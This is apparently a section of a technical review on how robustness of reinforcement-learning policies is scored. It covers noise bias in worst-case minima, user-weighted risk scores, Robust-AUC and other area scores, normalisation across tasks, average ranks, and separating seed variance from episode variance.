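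This error makes the worst-case score too low, while leaving settings untested makes it too high, and the two errors don't reliably cancel. The bias from noise also grows as the mesh gets finer. For the same policy and standard error, the expected minimum is about 423 with 10 settings and 338 with 1,000. A finer mesh may therefore lower the score because it includes a setting where the policy is really weak, or only because it adds more noisy estimates, and a reader can't tell which from the minimum alone.

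The bias can also favour one method over another. If a second policy also has a true return of 500 in every setting, but its returns vary less between episodes, with a standard error of 25, its expected minimum over 125 settings is about 435. Its worst-case score would appear to be 65 points higher than the first policy's, although their true worst cases are identical.

The simplest remedy is to choose the worst setting from one batch of episodes and score it on a fresh batch. In the example, this gives the correct expected score of 500. When the settings really differ, this method tends to overestimate the lowest return, because the setting it picks may not be the worst. Suppose one of the 125 settings has a true return of 400 and the rest stay at 500. The evaluator would pick the bad setting only about 30 per cent of the time, so the fresh score would average about 470. The ordinary minimum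 would average about 360, which is closer to the true 400. Van Hasselt shows more generally that the remedy can have a larger bias than the estimate it replaces. Reporting both scores is more informative, since on average they fall on either side of the lowest true return in the mesh.

*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes swapping the two batches and averaging the results, which makes the estimate steadier. An evaluator can also rerun the 20 or so lowest settings with many more episodes. This requires far fewer extra episodes than adding them across the whole mesh, where halving the standard error takes four times as many.

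Less extreme statistics have the same bias to a smaller degree, though the plain mean does not have it. With 125 equal settings, the expected 10 per cent quantile is about 436 and the expected mean of the worst 10 per cent is about 412.

### Should the user choose the weights?

You, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no fixed statistic can suit everyone. The worst case may be extremely rare, such as a power failure in a robot, and some users will accept more risk than others. Their score gives more weight to environments where the policy does badly and lets the user decide how much more:

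$$E(\pi)=\int D(p)\,J(\pi,p)\,W\big(h(\pi,p)\big)\,dp,\qquad W(x)=(k+1)(1-x)^k$$

Here $p$ stands for the physical parameters of an environment, $D(p)$ for how likely they are, and $J(\pi,p)$ for the policy's expected return there. The rank $h$ is the probability that the policy does no better in a randomly drawn environment than in the given one, so it is close to 0 in the worst environments and 1 in the best. The user picks $k$. At $k=0$, every environment has its ordinary weight, so the score is the mean. At $k=1$, the worst half gets 75 per cent of the weight. At $k=21$, the worst tenth gets about 90 per cent, and as $k$ grows further the score approaches the minimum.

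For the two friction policies, setting $k$ to 1 weights the five returns 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04, from lowest to highest. A then scores 456 and B 570. A has a slightly higher mean, but B scores higher once $k$ exceeds about 0.055, so even a small preference for safety favors B.

You and colleagues found a similar reversal on a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target. They compared domain randomisation with EPOpt, a method that trains on the worst few of the episodes it collects:

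| $k$ | Domain randomisation | EPOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.28 ± 1.21 | 17.83 ± 0.49 |
| 1 | 10.86 ± 2.34 | 12.57 ± 0.59 |
| 21 | −1.90 ± 3.73 | −0.14 ± 1.79 |

With six seeds, domain randomisation's lead on the mean is fairly convincing, but EPOpt's leads at higher $k$ are less certain. Still, reporting only one value of $k$ would have hidden the two methods' different strengths.

The main objection to user-chosen weights is that in a research paper the user is usually the method's inventor, who can choose the value of $k$ at which their method does best. Scores from papers that use different values of $k$ also can't be compared. The assumed likelihoods $D$ are a second choice. In five of the six tasks, You and colleagues drew the robot's density from a bell curve between 750 and 1,250, with about 95 per cent of the draws between 833 and 1,167, so the extremes hardly affected the score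 except at high $k$.

Training can also bias the comparison. The stronger version of the proposed method beat all four older methods on all six tasks at $k=1$, but it had been trained for that score using knowledge of the test distribution. This result shows that a method can be trained to suit a chosen preference, which is useful to someone who has one. It is weaker evidence that the method is more robust in general.

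Fixing the statistic makes results easier to compare and harder to manipulate, but it imposes one attitude to risk on everyone. The minimum would rank the friction policies the same way for a delivery robot that can try again and for a robot that carries patients. For comparisons between papers, it seems best to fix a small set of statistics in advance, including the mean and at least one measure of the tail. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, similarly recommend using several metrics for planning decisions and keeping the mean separate from the spread, so that the trade-off between them stays visible.

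User-chosen weights are more useful to someone who has to pick a policy for a particular job. If researchers report the returns at every tested setting, that person can calculate a score with their own weights, and the researchers don't have to guess the right $k$.

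## Area-under-the-curve scores

An evaluator who has tested a policy at many values of one parameter can plot a parameter-return curve and use the area under it as a score. Zhang and colleagues proposed one such score, Robust-AUC, as a standard metric. Other researchers score policies under attack the same way, with the attack budget on the horizontal axis instead of a physical parameter. An area score lets evaluators compare curves by number instead of by eye, but it depends on the range the curve covers and the scale of the horizontal axis.

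### How Robust-AUC works

Zhang and colleagues calculate the score in five steps:

1. Train five policies in the nominal environment, each from a different seed.
2. Choose one physical parameter and a range for it, and take 20 values from that range.
3. Run each policy for 20 episodes at every value, which gives 100 returns per value.
4. At each value, record the 10 per cent quantile of the 100 returns, which is the level that about nine in ten episodes exceed.
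5. Draw a curve through the 20 quantiles, measure the area under it and divide by the width of the range.

In symbols, with $q_{0.1}(v)$ for the quantile at parameter value $v$:

$$\text{Robust-AUC}=\frac{1}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}\int_{v_{\min}}^{v_{\max}}q_{0.1}(v)\,dv$$

The highest possible return in their tasks is 1,000, so the score also runs from 0 to 1,000.

Robust-AUC takes its name from the AUC used to judge classifiers, which is the area under a graph of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. Both rates are proportions, so the axes of that graph always run from 0 to 1. The horizontal axis of Robust-AUC is a physical quantity such as pole length, so someone has to choose its range.

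Dividing by the width improves on an earlier area score. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) added up the returns at evenly spaced noise levels and multiplied the sum by the step between levels. One of their walking policies had average returns of about 3,724, 2,522 and 938 at observation noise levels of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. For these levels, their formula gives about 1,437, which isn't on the same scale as the returns and would grow if they added a fourth level. Dividing by the width puts the score on that scale. It also removes the effect of units, because measuring a pole in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the area and the width by the same factor.

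Zhao and colleagues used the area under the curve because an evaluator may not know how strong the noise will be when the policy is in use. They also compared seven variants of one training algorithm on five tasks with four kinds of disturbance. In 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance, variants with higher returns in training tended to have lower area scores in testing. Each correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only seven variants, but the overall pattern suggests that choosing a method by its training return can lead to a fragile one.

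Because step 3 pools the seeds, Robust-AUC mixes robustness with reliability across training runs, and the mixture depends on the number of seeds. If four of the five policies always earn 900 at some pole length and the fifth always earns 200, then 20 of the 100 returns are 200, and so is the 10 per cent quantile. With 20 seeds and one bad policy, only 5 per cent of the returns would be 200, and the quantile would be 900. If one training run in 20 fails, a researcher who uses five seeds has about a 23 per cent chance of including at least one failure, which would then largely determine the score.

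Beside each score, Zhang and colleagues print an uncertainty, which is the area between a lower and a higher quantile curve. In their tests on a real robot, they use the 5 and 15 per cent quantiles for the same purpose. The uncertainty shows how spread out the poor returns are. It isn't a standard error, so running more episodes would not shrink it towards zero.

### Results on six tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared six training methods, including their own, Adv-USR. They ranked the methods by Robust-AUC for each of a task's four parameters, then averaged each method's ranks. The table shows ordinary training and Adv-USR on two tasks, with the printed uncertainty in brackets.

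| Task | Parameter | Ordinary training | Adv-USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Pole length | 393 (22) | 431 (2) |
| | Pole mass | 155 (5) | 193 (2) |
| | Joint damping | 137 (5) | 170 (1) |
| | Slider damping | 784 (9) | 819 (3) |
| | Average rank | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| Two-legged robot, standing | Thigh length | 487 (41) | 506 (50) |
| | Torso length | 614 (41) | 624 (46) |
| | Joint damping | 607 (115) | 515 (126) |
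| | Ground friction | 947 (22) | 946 (16) |
| | Average rank | 2.50 | 2.25 |

On the swing-up task, Adv-USR scores higher than ordinary training on every parameter. On the standing task, Adv-USR has the better average rank, but ordinary training leads by 92 points on joint damping and has a higher mean across the four scores, at 664 against 647. Which method wins on the standing task therefore depends on whether the evaluator averages ranks or areas.

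Ranks ignore how far apart the scores are. On the standing task, all six methods score between 941 and 947 for ground friction, a spread well within the printed uncertainties. Yet their order counts as much as it does for joint damping, where the scores run from 388 to 607. The most extreme case is slider damping on the task of keeping an upright pole balanced, where the six scores lie between 999.3 and 999.6 but the best method still ranks 1st and the worst 6th.

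Results on the other tasks were mixed. Adv-USR did very well on the four-legged walking task, with an average rank of 1.25 and a score for ground friction of 970, against 684 for ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues write that it had the best average rank throughout, but in their table for the two-legged walking task, a simple penalty on network weights ranks higher, at 2.00 against 2.25. On the four-legged running task, Adv-USR ties with two other methods at 3.00 in the printed ranks. If the ranks are recalculated from the printed areas, one of those methods, another weight penalty, takes sole first place at 2.50. The evidence for Adv-USR is strong on two of the six tasks and fairly weak on the rest.

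### An average under uniform weights

Dividing the area by the width of the parameter range gives the average height of the curve. Robust-AUC is therefore a mean of low quantiles instead of average returns, with equal weight on every parameter value in the range. The low quantiles make the score reflect unlucky outcomes at each parameter value, but the values where the policy performs worst get no extra weight.

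Two policies can have the same mean return but very different Robust-AUC scores. Suppose a hypothetical policy earns nothing in one episode out of five and 1,000 in the others, at every pole length. A second earns 1,000 in every episode over four fifths of the range of pole lengths and nothing over the remaining fifth. Both have a mean return of 800, but the first has a Robust-AUC of 0, because its 10 per cent quantile is zero at every pole length, and the second has a Robust-AUC of about 800.

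Zhang and colleagues describe the 10 per cent quantile as a measure of worst-case performance. That is reasonable for the episodes at one setting, but they train policies to do well in the worst environment, whereas the score averages over environments. The second policy would be a poor solution to the max-min problem, since its worst-case return is zero.

A high score does limit how widespread failure can be. If returns run from 0 to 1,000 and the score is $S$, the curve can lie below a level $c$ over at most this share of the range:

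$$\frac{1000-S}{1000-c}$$

Adv-USR scored 970 for friction on the four-legged walking task, so its curve can be below 500 over at most 6 per cent of the range. Ordinary training scored 684, which allows up to 63 per cent. Neither score rules out a complete failure at a single friction value, and a middling score gives very little information about where or how badly a policy fails.

The two end points of the range also have half the weight of the others if the 20 values are evenly spaced and straight lines join the points. A policy whose return falls from 1,000 to zero only at the last value loses just 26 points. This weighting reduces the penalty for failure at the extremes, where policies often fail first and an evaluator might most want a strict score.

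The area also barely depends on the order of the returns along the axis. A policy that fails close to the nominal value can have the same score as one that fails far from it, although Zhang and colleagues write that Robust-AUC describes the "correlation between returns and the perturbed physical variables". Readers need the curve itself to distinguish the two policies, and the one that fails close to the nominal value would be much worse for a robot that will mostly work near nominal conditions.

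### Scores for attacks of increasing strength

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, proposed two similar scores for policies under attack. Their method is for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. They objected that earlier papers had shown robustness only by comparing return curves. For a policy with returns $R_1,\dots,R_N$ at $N$ increasing attack budgets, they define:

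$$\text{robust score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i,\qquad \text{weighted robust score}=\frac{2}{N(N+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}i\,R_i$$

The first is a plain mean. The second gives more weight to stronger attacks, which they consider more important in many real situations. With three budgets, the weights are one sixth, one third and one half.

The two scores can rank policies differently. Suppose policy A earns 1,000, 700 and 300 as the attack grows, and policy B earns 650, 600 and 550. A has the higher plain score, 667 to 600, but B has the higher weighted score, 583 to 550.

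With many budgets, the stronger half of the attacks gets about 75 per cent of the weight, so Yang and colleagues' score is close to that of You and colleagues with $k$ set to 1. The two weightings are practically the same if a policy's return falls steadily as the attack grows. They differ when a stronger attack does less harm than a weaker one, because Yang and colleagues weight attacks by size, while You and colleagues weight them by damage.

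Yang and colleagues' results contain a small reversal of this kind. They rescaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, and tested three methods with attack budgets up to 0.3. On a cheetah task with random noise, the rival method EDAC scored higher than RORL on the plain score (59.2 to 58.6) but lower on the weighted score (57.0 to 57.4). These gaps are tiny, and the tables include no uncertainty estimates. A third method, SAC-10, beat both on both scores, so the claim that RORL "consistently outperforms" its rivals doesn't hold for random noise.

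It holds much better for optimised attacks. Averaged over all five types of attack on the walker, RORL scored 71.2 and EDAC 59.7. Weighting the score increased RORL's lead from 11.5 to 16 points. Weighting can also raise the score of a policy that never learned its task. SAC-10 scored 0.95 on the hopper, barely above a random policy, and its weighted score was slightly higher, at 1.03, as if stronger attacks helped it.

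A plain mean assumes that the budgets are evenly spaced. *ARB4WM*, the benchmark for agents with a learned world model, uses the trapezoidal rule instead, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas beneath them. For returns $R(\epsilon_0),\dots,R(\epsilon_K)$ at increasing budgets, the area is:

$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{R(\epsilon_k)+R(\epsilon_{k+1})}{2}\,(\epsilon_{k+1}-\epsilon_k)$$

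One of its experiments uses budgets of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. The trapezoidal rule accounts for the closer spacing of the three smallest budgets and gives them 37.5 per cent of the weight, whereas a plain mean would give them half.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues then convert the area into a score they call clean-normalised AUC, or nAUC:

$$\text{nAUC}=\frac{\text{AUC}}{(\epsilon_K-\epsilon_0)\,C}$$

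$C$ is a constant, set to 1,000 for the control tasks and 1 for the robot-arm tasks, although its name suggests that it is the agent's own return without an attack. The paper introduces the score by pointing out that agents differ in that return. But an agent that earned 859 in every control task and lost nothing under attack would score 0.859, not 1.

The choice of constant affects how close the agents' scores are. Under the attack that disrupts the world model's predictions, Dreamer has an nAUC of 0.402 on the control tasks and Dreamer-InfoNCE has 0.382. Their average returns without an attack are 943 and 903. Normalizing by each agent's own return without an attack instead gives about 0.426 and 0.423, so most of Dreamer's lead comes from its higher return without an attack.

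nAUC is probably the safer choice for a main score because it does not divide by the agent's own return, and dividing by that return favors agents that score low even without disturbances. The RoAd-RL library of Mohan and colleagues divides by the area under the curve for the agent's undisturbed run, which is how its poorly trained landing agent could score above 1.

### How the range and the axis change the winner

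An area score makes it harder to hide poor performance in part of the range by leaving out a few test points. If the tested values are close together, every part of the stated range contributes to the area, and moving the values slightly hardly changes it. The score also ranks two policies whose curves cross, but the author still chooses the range, and a wider or narrower one can reverse the ranking.

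For example, between 0.5 and 1.5 times the nominal friction, policy A peaks at 1,000 and falls to 300 at both ends, while policy B stays between 550 and 650. Suppose further tests at 0.25 and 1.75 times the nominal friction both give 50 for A and 500 for B. The table shows the area under each policy's curve divided by the width of the range, for three ranges and two kinds of axis.

| Range of friction | Axis | A | B |
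|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Ordinary | 675 | 600 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Logarithmic | 663 | 598 |
| 0.25 to 1.75 | Ordinary | 508 | 575 |
| 0.25 to 1.75 | Logarithmic | 450 | 566 |
| 0.5 to 1.75 | Ordinary | 575 | 585 |
| 0.5 to 1.75 | Logarithmic | 603 | 589 |

On the narrowest range, policy A leads policy B by 75 points. Their plain means over the same range differ by only 10 points. The gap is larger under the trapezoidal rule because the rule halves the weight of the two ends, where A does badly. Widening the range in both directions puts B ahead by 67 points, although neither policy has changed. Dividing the area by the width of the range does not prevent this reversal.

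On a logarithmic axis, the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5 is as long as the stretch from 0.5 to 1. On the widest range, it takes up 36 per cent of the logarithmic axis but only 17 per cent of the ordinary one. A performs poorly there, so the logarithmic axis lowers its score further. If the evaluator extends only the upper end, to 1.75, B scores higher on the ordinary axis but A scores higher on the logarithmic one, which shortens the high-friction stretch where A fails.

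The effect is much larger for ranges that cover several orders of magnitude. The cart-pole's joint damping runs from a nominal 0.000002 up to 0.2. A policy that earned a reward of 1,000 at damping values up to 0.02 and nothing above that would score about 100 on a linear axis and about 800 on a logarithmic one. Ordinary training got a Robust-AUC of 137 for this parameter, which looks very poor, but a policy could get that score while coping with more than 10,000 times the nominal damping.

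Evaluators can also choose to divide each area by the policy's own nominal return. On the narrowest range with an ordinary axis, this changes A's score from 675 to 0.675 and B's from 600 to 0.92, which puts B well ahead although A has the larger area.

No range or axis is correct for every use, but if researchers publish the return at every tested value, others can recalculate the area over a range that suits them. Zhang, Tan and colleagues did something similar when they compared constant attacks with occasional ones. The two experiments used different sets of budgets, so the researchers recalculated the scores for constant attacks using only the four budgets the experiments shared.

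### The debate over robustness curves in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers have had a similar argument. They commonly report how often a classifier is right when an attacker may change each image by up to a fixed threshold. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting performance against the size of the change instead, so that the result would not depend on a single threshold. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that the choice of threshold and the measure of distance between images can heavily bias rankings made at a single threshold. It recommended whole curves as the standard tool, but noted that they take a lot of computation because the evaluator has to find the smallest change to each image that makes the classifier wrong.

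Both papers recommend the curve rather than the area under it. A later dispute shows the risk of relying on the area. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) examines a popular score for classifiers with proven robustness guarantees. Such a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. This label provably stays the same for any change to the image smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius. The radius grows with the share of copies that agree, and counts as zero if the label is wrong. The score is the average radius over all images, which equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

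Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high average radius if the evaluator uses enough noisy copies. In their example, half the images belong to each of two classes. One classifier always gives the same answer, and the other labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every image correctly:

| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | 90 per cent correct |
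|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice, and beyond 200 copies the useless classifier stays ahead.

This happens because the radius grows very quickly as agreement approaches 100 per cent. Raising the share of correct copies from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds as much to an image's radius as raising it from 0 to 76 per cent. A method can therefore raise its average radius more by perfecting easy images than by learning hard ones. Sun and colleagues confirmed this by discarding hard images during training and making other changes that favoured easy ones. They reached the best average radius yet reported on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They also found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted their models and claimed the best results in the field. Seven based that claim on average radius alone.

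Robust-AUC avoids the most extreme part of this problem. Its range is fixed and returns have an upper limit, so a policy can't gain an unlimited score from the easy part of the curve. But a method can still improve its Robust-AUC by raising returns near the nominal setting while getting worse at the extremes, and researchers who judged progress by this score alone would count that as an improvement. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of agreement across images. For policies, the equivalent is to publish the curve with the score.

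### How far area scores have spread

Robust-AUC has not become the standard its inventors hoped for. A search of preprints since mid-2023 found no later paper that uses the name, though a single search could easily miss one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) still compares three methods by showing their returns as mass and friction vary, first separately and then together on a grid. *Robust Gymnasium* usually reports the return in the original environment. It mentions CVaR, the worst case and the average as alternatives, but not an area under a curve.

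More papers use the idea behind the score than use its name. Wu and colleagues average over a preset range of masses and frictions, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* does the same. If the values are evenly spaced, this average is almost an area score, apart from the weight of the end points. The main differences are that these papers average ordinary returns instead of low quantiles and vary two parameters together. Their scores also depend on the chosen range, which is easier to overlook when the score is simply called an average.

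The label "AUC" is also ambiguous. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) uses it for the area under the learning curve, with training time on the horizontal axis and lower values being better. The paper judges robustness by comparing this area in normal and disrupted traffic. This AUC measures how efficiently an agent learns, whereas a Robust-AUC measures how well a finished policy copes with change.

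*Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) instead reports worst-case results. It tests a policy on a square grid of two parameters, such as body mass and friction, with the nominal environment in the centre. For each distance from the centre, counted in grid steps, it reports the lowest average return among the settings at that distance. The resulting curve shows how far conditions can move before some combination makes the policy fail. An area score would obscure that failure by averaging it with the results from other settings.

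Part of this curve's decline may come from noise, which lowers the minimum more when there are more settings, and there are 8 settings at a distance of one step and 40 at a distance of five. The curve also depends on the step size the author chooses for each parameter. If one step adds 5 per cent to the mass but halves the friction, the curve will mostly reflect the change in friction.

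## Comparing results across tasks and training runs

Success on one task is weak evidence that a method is robust in general, so most papers test several tasks and average the results. Raw returns can't be averaged this way because each task has its own units and range. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the return in a maze task is the number of goals reached in 300 steps, while the return in a reaching task is a negative distance, with 0 as the best possible value. Averaging these with a return of 3,000 from a hopper task would produce a meaningless number.

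The problem remains even when every return is in reward points. In the RRLS tests, domain randomisation had a higher worst-case return than RARL on the cheetah, the hopper and the walker. But a plain average over all five robots would put RARL ahead, by 13,820 to 13,736, because RARL did better on the humanoid, where returns are around 65,000. RARL's lead on the humanoid was 2,935, about a tenth of the variation between domain randomisation's training seeds.

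### Scaling by rival methods

Zouitine and colleagues put the RRLS tasks on one scale by using two of the methods they compared as reference points. If $v$ is a method's return on a task, its normalised score is

$$\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{\left|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}\right|}$$

TD3, the ordinary training method, therefore scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 if it beats TD3. The scale is easy to read, since 0.5 means half of M2TD3's improvement over ordinary training. But everything depends on the gap between the two references, as the worst-case results for two robots show:

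| | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 114 | 64,577 |
| M2TD3 | 2,214 | 71,901 |
| Gap between them | 2,100 | 7,324 |
| Domain randomisation, raw | 1,318 ± 778 | 64,887 ± 30,049 |
| Domain randomisation, normalised | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 0.04 ± 4.10 |

Relative to its mean, domain randomisation's return varied more between seeds on the walker (59 per cent) than on the humanoid (46 per cent). But its normalised spread is 11 times as large on the humanoid, because the references' returns differ by only about a tenth there. If they had differed by 732 instead of 7,324, the spread would have been 41 and the score 0.42, even with the same policies.

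Zouitine and colleagues call the 4.1 a variance, although it is a standard deviation. They rightly take it as a sign that the methods are hard to compare on this robot, but it doesn't show that domain randomisation is unusually erratic there.

The reference returns are also uncertain. With ten seeds, TD3's mean return on the humanoid has a standard error of about 5,250. If a rerun of TD3 gave a mean one standard error higher and every other result stayed the same, domain randomisation's average score over the five robots would fall from 0.52 to 0.035 and RARL's from 0.33 to 0.043, putting RARL ahead. Even if the measured gap between TD3 and M2TD3 were exactly right, rerunning both with ten new seeds would put TD3 ahead about one time in five, and M2TD3 would then score −1 instead of the intended 1.

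*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) identifies a related problem in Procgen, a set of 16 video games. Researchers often normalised scores on these games by dividing them by the scores of PPO, a common training method. A few games then had very high normalised scores and dominated the mean. The paper recommends instead scaling each game's scores between their estimated minimum and maximum.

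### Fixed reference values

Chen and colleagues use fixed reference values, often called anchors. For a mean return $\bar R$, the score is

$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

On the hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20.27, the return of a policy that acts at random, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234.3, the return of an expert policy. Both anchors come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded experience. A return of 1,000 scores 31 on the hopper but only 10 on the cheetah, whose anchors are about −280 and 12,135. A spread of 500 on the hopper is always 15 points, however other methods perform. Fixed anchors also avoid the bias from dividing by a policy's own nominal return.

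Only four of the tasks have anchors from D4RL. For the others, the upper anchor is the highest possible reward on the reaching task, a "solved" threshold of 900 on a car-racing task, and the nominal return of a trained policy on four more. On the spacecraft landing task, that policy comes from IQL, an offline method that is also in the comparison. A score of 100 therefore means the highest possible reward on the reaching task, but on the landing task it means matching IQL's return without disturbances.

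The choice of anchor also affects how much a task counts in an average, and a weak reference policy gives its task more influence. The landing task's anchors are −213.9 and 136.9, so an extra 35 points of return raises the score by 10. If a better reference policy had set the upper anchor at 200, the same improvement would have raised the score by 8.5.

This is still a better basis for comparing papers than the RRLS scale, provided everyone uses the printed values. Retraining IQL then doesn't change the scale. The advantage disappears if each group calculates its own anchors. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) had to do this in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for 11 robot tasks with no known maximum. They used the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments, so adding another method could have changed the scale.

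### Average ranks

Average ranks, which Zhang and colleagues use to combine their Robust-AUC scores, require no anchors at all. But besides ignoring the size of a difference, they depend on which methods are in the comparison. In this invented example, the first three columns of numbers are normalised scores:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Average rank, A and B only | Average rank, all four |
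|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 71 | 20 | 54.0 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 80 | 73.3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 50 | 56.7 | | 2.67 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 40 | 46.7 | | 3.67 |

When the ranking includes only A and B, A has the better average rank, because its two one-point wins count for more than its 60-point loss. Adding C and D puts B ahead, although neither wins a task and A's and B's scores don't change. An author can therefore change which method ranks first by choosing which weaker methods to include.

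Ranks protect against a single extreme task. For the RRLS worst-case returns, the average rank is 2.2 for domain randomisation and 2.6 for RARL. If TD3's return on the humanoid rose by one standard error, these would become 2.4 and 2.8. Their order would stay the same, whereas the same change reverses it on the normalised scale. Average ranks are a useful check on a mean score but a poor replacement for it when the size of a failure matters.

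### Weighting disturbances and tasks

Even when results share a common scale, an evaluator must decide how much each should count. Suppose an evaluator tests two policies at eight levels of gravity and two levels of sensor noise. The first scores 80 at every level of gravity and 20 at both levels of noise. The second scores 60 throughout. Averaging all ten settings gives the first policy 68 and the second 60, but the first ranks higher only because the evaluator tested more levels of gravity than of noise. Averaging within each disturbance first, then across the two, gives 50 and 60.

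Chen and colleagues average in stages. With $C_{tf}$ as the settings of disturbance $f$ on task $t$, $F_t$ as the disturbances on that task and $T$ as the tasks, the overall score is

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{|F_t|}\sum_{f\in F_t}\frac{1}{|C_{tf}|}\sum_{c\in C_{tf}}S_{tfc}$$

This matters because the test grid is uneven. For methods that learn by interacting with the environment, it has 110 disturbed settings, with 24 for each of three walking or running robots and 8 for the reaching task. Pooling all the settings would give the three robots together 65 per cent of the weight and the reaching task 7 per cent. Staged averages give each of the six tasks a sixth of the weight.

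Walking and running still get half of the weight because they make up three of the six tasks. Adding a stage that averages within each family of tasks would reduce this to a quarter. The weights also depend on what counts as one disturbance. On the hopper, gravity, body shape and motor strength each get a third of the weight, but an author who split body shape into leg length and foot size would give it half. Averaging in stages prevents the number of test points from setting the weights by accident, but the author still chooses the categories.

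### Seeds, episodes and settings

Returns in a robustness test vary for three reasons. Different training seeds produce different policies, the same policy has good and bad episodes, and some settings are harder than others. The test is meant to measure the variation between settings, so error bars shouldn't include it. The other two are sources of error, and they shrink at different rates.

Suppose an evaluator trains $n$ policies from different seeds and runs each for $m$ episodes at one setting. If $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the policies' true mean returns and $\sigma_e$ that of one policy's returns across episodes, the standard error of the overall mean is

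$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}}$$

Extra episodes reduce only the second term. The next table applies the formula to the numbers of seeds and episodes in three papers, assuming both standard deviations are 100. The last column gives the result of wrongly treating every episode as an independent sample.

| Source | Seeds | Episodes per seed at each setting | Standard error | If all episodes were independent |
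|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zouitine and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| Zhang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | 5 | 20 | 46 | 14 |

The ten-seed design is more precise even though it uses half as many episodes, but the mistaken calculation makes it look less precise. Chen and colleagues avoid this mistake by averaging within each seed first. Zhang and colleagues compute each quantile from 100 returns, but those returns come from only five training runs.

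Pooling can also hide how policies fail. Imagine five policies tested at five pole lengths. Each earns 1,000 at four of the lengths and nothing at the fifth, and no two fail at the same length. The following summaries are all correct:

- The mean return over the policies is 800 at every length, so the lowest of these means is 800.
- Each policy's own lowest return is 0.
- The 10 per cent quantile of the pooled episodes is 0 at every length, so the Robust-AUC is 0.
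- Each policy's own quantile, averaged over the five lengths, is 800.

The first summary hides the fact that every policy has a fatal weakness, and the third makes it look as if no policy works anywhere. Scoring each policy separately and then reporting the mean and spread over seeds avoids both problems. These scores also describe what a user would get, since a robot normally runs one policy rather than an average of five.

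### From reliability metrics to interval estimates

Researchers were concerned about variation between runs in ordinary reinforcement learning well before the recent robustness benchmarks. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed metrics for variation over time within a training run, between training runs, and between repeated trials of a finished policy. For each, it measures dispersion by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) and risk by CVaR (the mean of the worst fraction of results).

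Chan and colleagues applied their reliability metrics to five methods on simulated robots and four methods on 60 Atari games. The methods with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. Chan and colleagues combine results across tasks by averaging ranks, as Zhang and colleagues do, but they also test whether a difference in rank could be due to chance. The test repeatedly shuffles the runs of two methods at random and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

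None of these metrics requires changing the environment, so a method could do well on all of them and still fail when the pole is longer. A robustness test could apply the last two kinds of metric at every environment setting to show whether a low return came from one bad training run or from occasional bad episodes of every policy.

Agarwal and colleagues focused on uncertainty in the overall score. They ran five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then sampled small groups of those runs to see how much published results depended on luck. The median score across games was so unstable that a reliable comparison needed about 50 to 100 runs, but most papers had used three or five. They recommended three tools for papers with few runs.

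The first is a stratified bootstrap interval. A program draws runs at random from each task's results, with replacement, until it has as many as the original experiment. It recalculates the overall score from these runs, repeats both steps thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the scores. These intervals worked well with ten runs per task but were too narrow with three. In a robustness test, the program should draw whole seeds, keeping each policy's results from all settings together, because a bad policy may do badly in many settings.

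The second tool is a performance profile, a graph of the share of runs that score above each threshold $\tau$. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each and normalised scores $x_{m,n}$, it plots

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_{m,n}>\tau]$$

where the last term is 1 if the score exceeds $\tau$ and 0 if not. Replacing tasks with test settings gives a useful picture of robustness. If 90 per cent of the combinations of policy and setting score above 60, a reader can see that directly, along with how far the other 10 per cent fall. The graph doesn't show which settings caused the failures, so it works best next to the parameter-return curves.

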